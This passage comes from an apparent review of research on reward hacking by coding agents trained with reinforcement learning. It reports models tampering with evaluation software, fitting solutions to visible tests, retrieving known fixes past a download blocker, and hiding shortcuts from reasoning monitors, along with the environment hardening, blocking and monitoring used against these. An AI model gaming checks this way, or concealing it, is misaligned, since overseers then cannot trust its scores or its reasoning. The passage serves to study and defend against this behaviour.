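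*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four open models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and all four learned to hack their rewards. Telling them not to do this delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, usually by citing efficiency or lack of time, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

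Changing the environment worked better. Thaman protected the files that affect scoring, limited what the agent could read, varied intermediate results and checked each step. Together, these changes reduced the shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 models' overall shortcut rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% may come from a different mix of tasks.) The models evidently didn't need the shortcuts to succeed. However, none of them had been trained in the protected environment, and training there would give a policy many thousands of attempts to find the remaining gaps.

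### Training with and without a blocker

This problem arose during the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next. The agent learned to fix bugs in real open-source projects, where the correct fix is often already public. As a standard precaution, the developers removed the parts of each project's history that could reveal the fix. But later in reinforcement learning, the agent began using its tools to retrieve the missing information from the internet.

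Turning off network access would have solved this, but agents need it to install software and read documentation. The developers instead added a blocker that refuses any command containing both a link to the project and a way to download from it, and returns an explanation to the agent.

The developers compared training with and without the blocker. Without it, the agent learned to look up solutions as it became more capable, so its benchmark score no longer measured only its ability to fix bugs. With the blocker, the average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130, which they interpret as a new ability to work on long tasks. They inspected rollouts by hand and report that the blocker "effectively eliminated" the hacking.

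The paper doesn't give a hacking rate for either run, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. A rule that matches particular words in a command can also miss a download written another way. The experiment still shows that a precaution that seems sufficient at the start of training can fail once the policy improves.

### The limits of rewards for code

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), also from the Qwen team, argues that this will keep happening. It says a coding reward should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust to exploitation by the policy. Automated tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges also scale well and can assess more of what users want, but policies learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow for millions of rollouts.

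The Qwen team checked how often one of its models used questionable methods in an environment that already had some protections, and how often those rollouts passed the tests:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the solution to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
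| Looking up an existing fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower success rate, so outcome rewards would not obviously reinforce them. Retrieving the solution was the least common behaviour in the table but had the highest success rate, which makes it the most likely to spread during training. These associations may not reflect each behaviour's effect on success. For example, the agent may tamper with the evaluation mainly on tasks it can't solve, which would make tampering look less effective than it is.

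Monitoring the agent's actions and filtering out flawed tasks cut the rate of tasks solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and raised the rate of tasks solved honestly from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the total alone would make the model look worse even though it solved many more tasks honestly.

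The filter removes tasks that no amount of skill can solve reliably, because their instructions are unclear or their tests check something the instructions never mention. The team had an agent inspect each task and its tests, and found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be flawed. Training without the flawed tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and left the third about the same. So when every rollout in a group fails on a coding task, the task may be either flawed or hard, and methods that concentrate on such groups could use much of their computation on tasks the model can't learn from.

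*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve, so developers must keep updating their checks. The Qwen team's experience supports regular updates, but it doesn't prove that every fixed check will fail. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. But the theorem is about all possible programs, and a check for one well-defined task can still be exact. For example, a fixed check for the answer 5333 would stay reliable however capable the policy became, as long as the policy couldn't read the answer or change the check. Most software tasks lack such a precise definition of success, and agents need broad access to their environment to complete them.
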